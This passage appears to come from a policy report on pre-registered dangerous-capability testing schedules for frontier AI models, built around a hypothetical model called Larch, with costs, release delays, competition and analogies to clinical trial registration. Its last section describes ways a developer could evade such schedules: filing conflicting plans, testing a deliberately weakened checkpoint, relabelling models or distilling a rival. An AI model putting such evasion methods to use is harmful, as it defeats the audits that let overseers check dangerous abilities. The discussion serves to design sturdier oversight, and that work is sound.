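| C is far below the threshold and a brief retest of D agrees | 19 April | 7 days | 28 days |
| C is close, but D stays below after a full round | 26 April | 14 days | 28 days |
| D reaches the threshold | 10 May | 28 days | 28 days |
| D's scores are still rising after 20 working days | 24 May | 42 days | 42 days |

If six models in ten gave the first result, two the second, and one each the third and fourth, the average delay would be 14 days, or about 29 with the outside guarantee. For most models, the guarantee would therefore add more delay than the schedule. The developer could shorten the longer delays by preparing safeguards as soon as a score came close. If Larch's developer had started on 9 April, when C solved 19 tasks, it could have released the model on 26 April.

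The schedule also requires more staff time. Larch's four testers spent an extra week on C and two weeks on D, or 60 staff-days in total, and a positive control might add another 10. The computing would be comparatively cheap. Fifty attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost about $20,000 at the AI Security Institute's average of about $10 for a long hacking run.

Reviewing the plan need not cause further delay, since Larch's developer filed it two weeks before the first test and an auditor could use that time. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans with an authority, and suggests that automation could make reviewing such plans much faster than it is in medicine. Automated checks could detect that a plan has no budget, but experts would still have to judge whether a stated budget was adequate.

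Delaying a release can also harm the public. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding back a model while the company uses it internally leaves society less prepared for what AI can do and concentrates power in the company. Its example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026 but had not released to the public four months later. The post acknowledges that waiting probably reduces misuse in the short term, and its conclusions are tentative.

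The schedule has this weakness because it delayed Larch's public release but not its internal use. The developer could partly fix this by also keeping D out of internal research until its tests ended. That would slow the company's own work, so it would be a harder promise to make than a later launch.

### Competitors who do not wait

A developer that waits two weeks to release a model may lose customers to one that does not. The safety benefit may shrink too, because people who want to misuse the model can turn to a rival with similar abilities. Voluntary schedules are therefore likely to work least well when developers are competing closely.

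Leading medical journals overcame a similar problem by requiring registration together, so researchers who refused could not simply take their trials to another journal in the group. Registration then rose sharply, but compliance was far from complete. Among the trials in Dechartres and colleagues' sample that began in July 2005 or later, researchers had registered only 52% before the trial started or within a month afterwards.

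AI developers need journals less than medical researchers do. Governments and large customers have more influence than journals because they could refuse to buy a model for sensitive work without a registered evaluation. A rival without one could still release its model first, but it could not sell the model to those customers or tell them it was below a danger threshold. Such refusals would have little effect on companies that give their models away or sell mainly to the public, so a legal minimum would be necessary for them.

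### Ways to get around a schedule

A developer could appear to comply with the limit of one plan per model while filing different plans in different places. Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes for a single trial, spread across two registers and a protocol from the same period. A single register would remedy this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before each major training run, and suggests that they might eventually have to submit their testing plans as part of a risk assessment. Each notice could carry a number that the company would have to use in every later plan and report.

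It is harder to prevent a developer from choosing a weak checkpoint to test. Larch's developer could save a version just after training that temporarily damaged the model's hacking skills, and test that version thoroughly. The schedule limits this by requiring a test of the release candidate and counting the highest score. An auditor should also choose one or two checkpoints at random from the company's training records. To avoid this check, the developer would have to falsify the records, which is a more serious offence than choosing a convenient version and harder to explain as an accident.

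A company could also relabel a new model as a minor update, or give it a name that falls outside the rules. If a plan exempted "mini" models, for example, companies might use that name for more of their models. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose rules for conference papers that could help prevent this. Their rules cover very large models, but also any paper that reports a test for certain dangerous abilities, whatever the model's size and whatever the result. Applying the second rule to developers could discourage them from running such tests, so an auditor would have to run a short set of its own on every new release.

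The register should also group all versions trained from the same pretrained model as one family, and compare each with the last version that had a full evaluation, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did. This would still miss a new model trained on Larch's answers, which could gain many of Larch's skills without sharing any of its weights. The results of the auditor's short tests should therefore determine whether a full evaluation is due, even when the company describes the model as new, small or unrelated to Larch.
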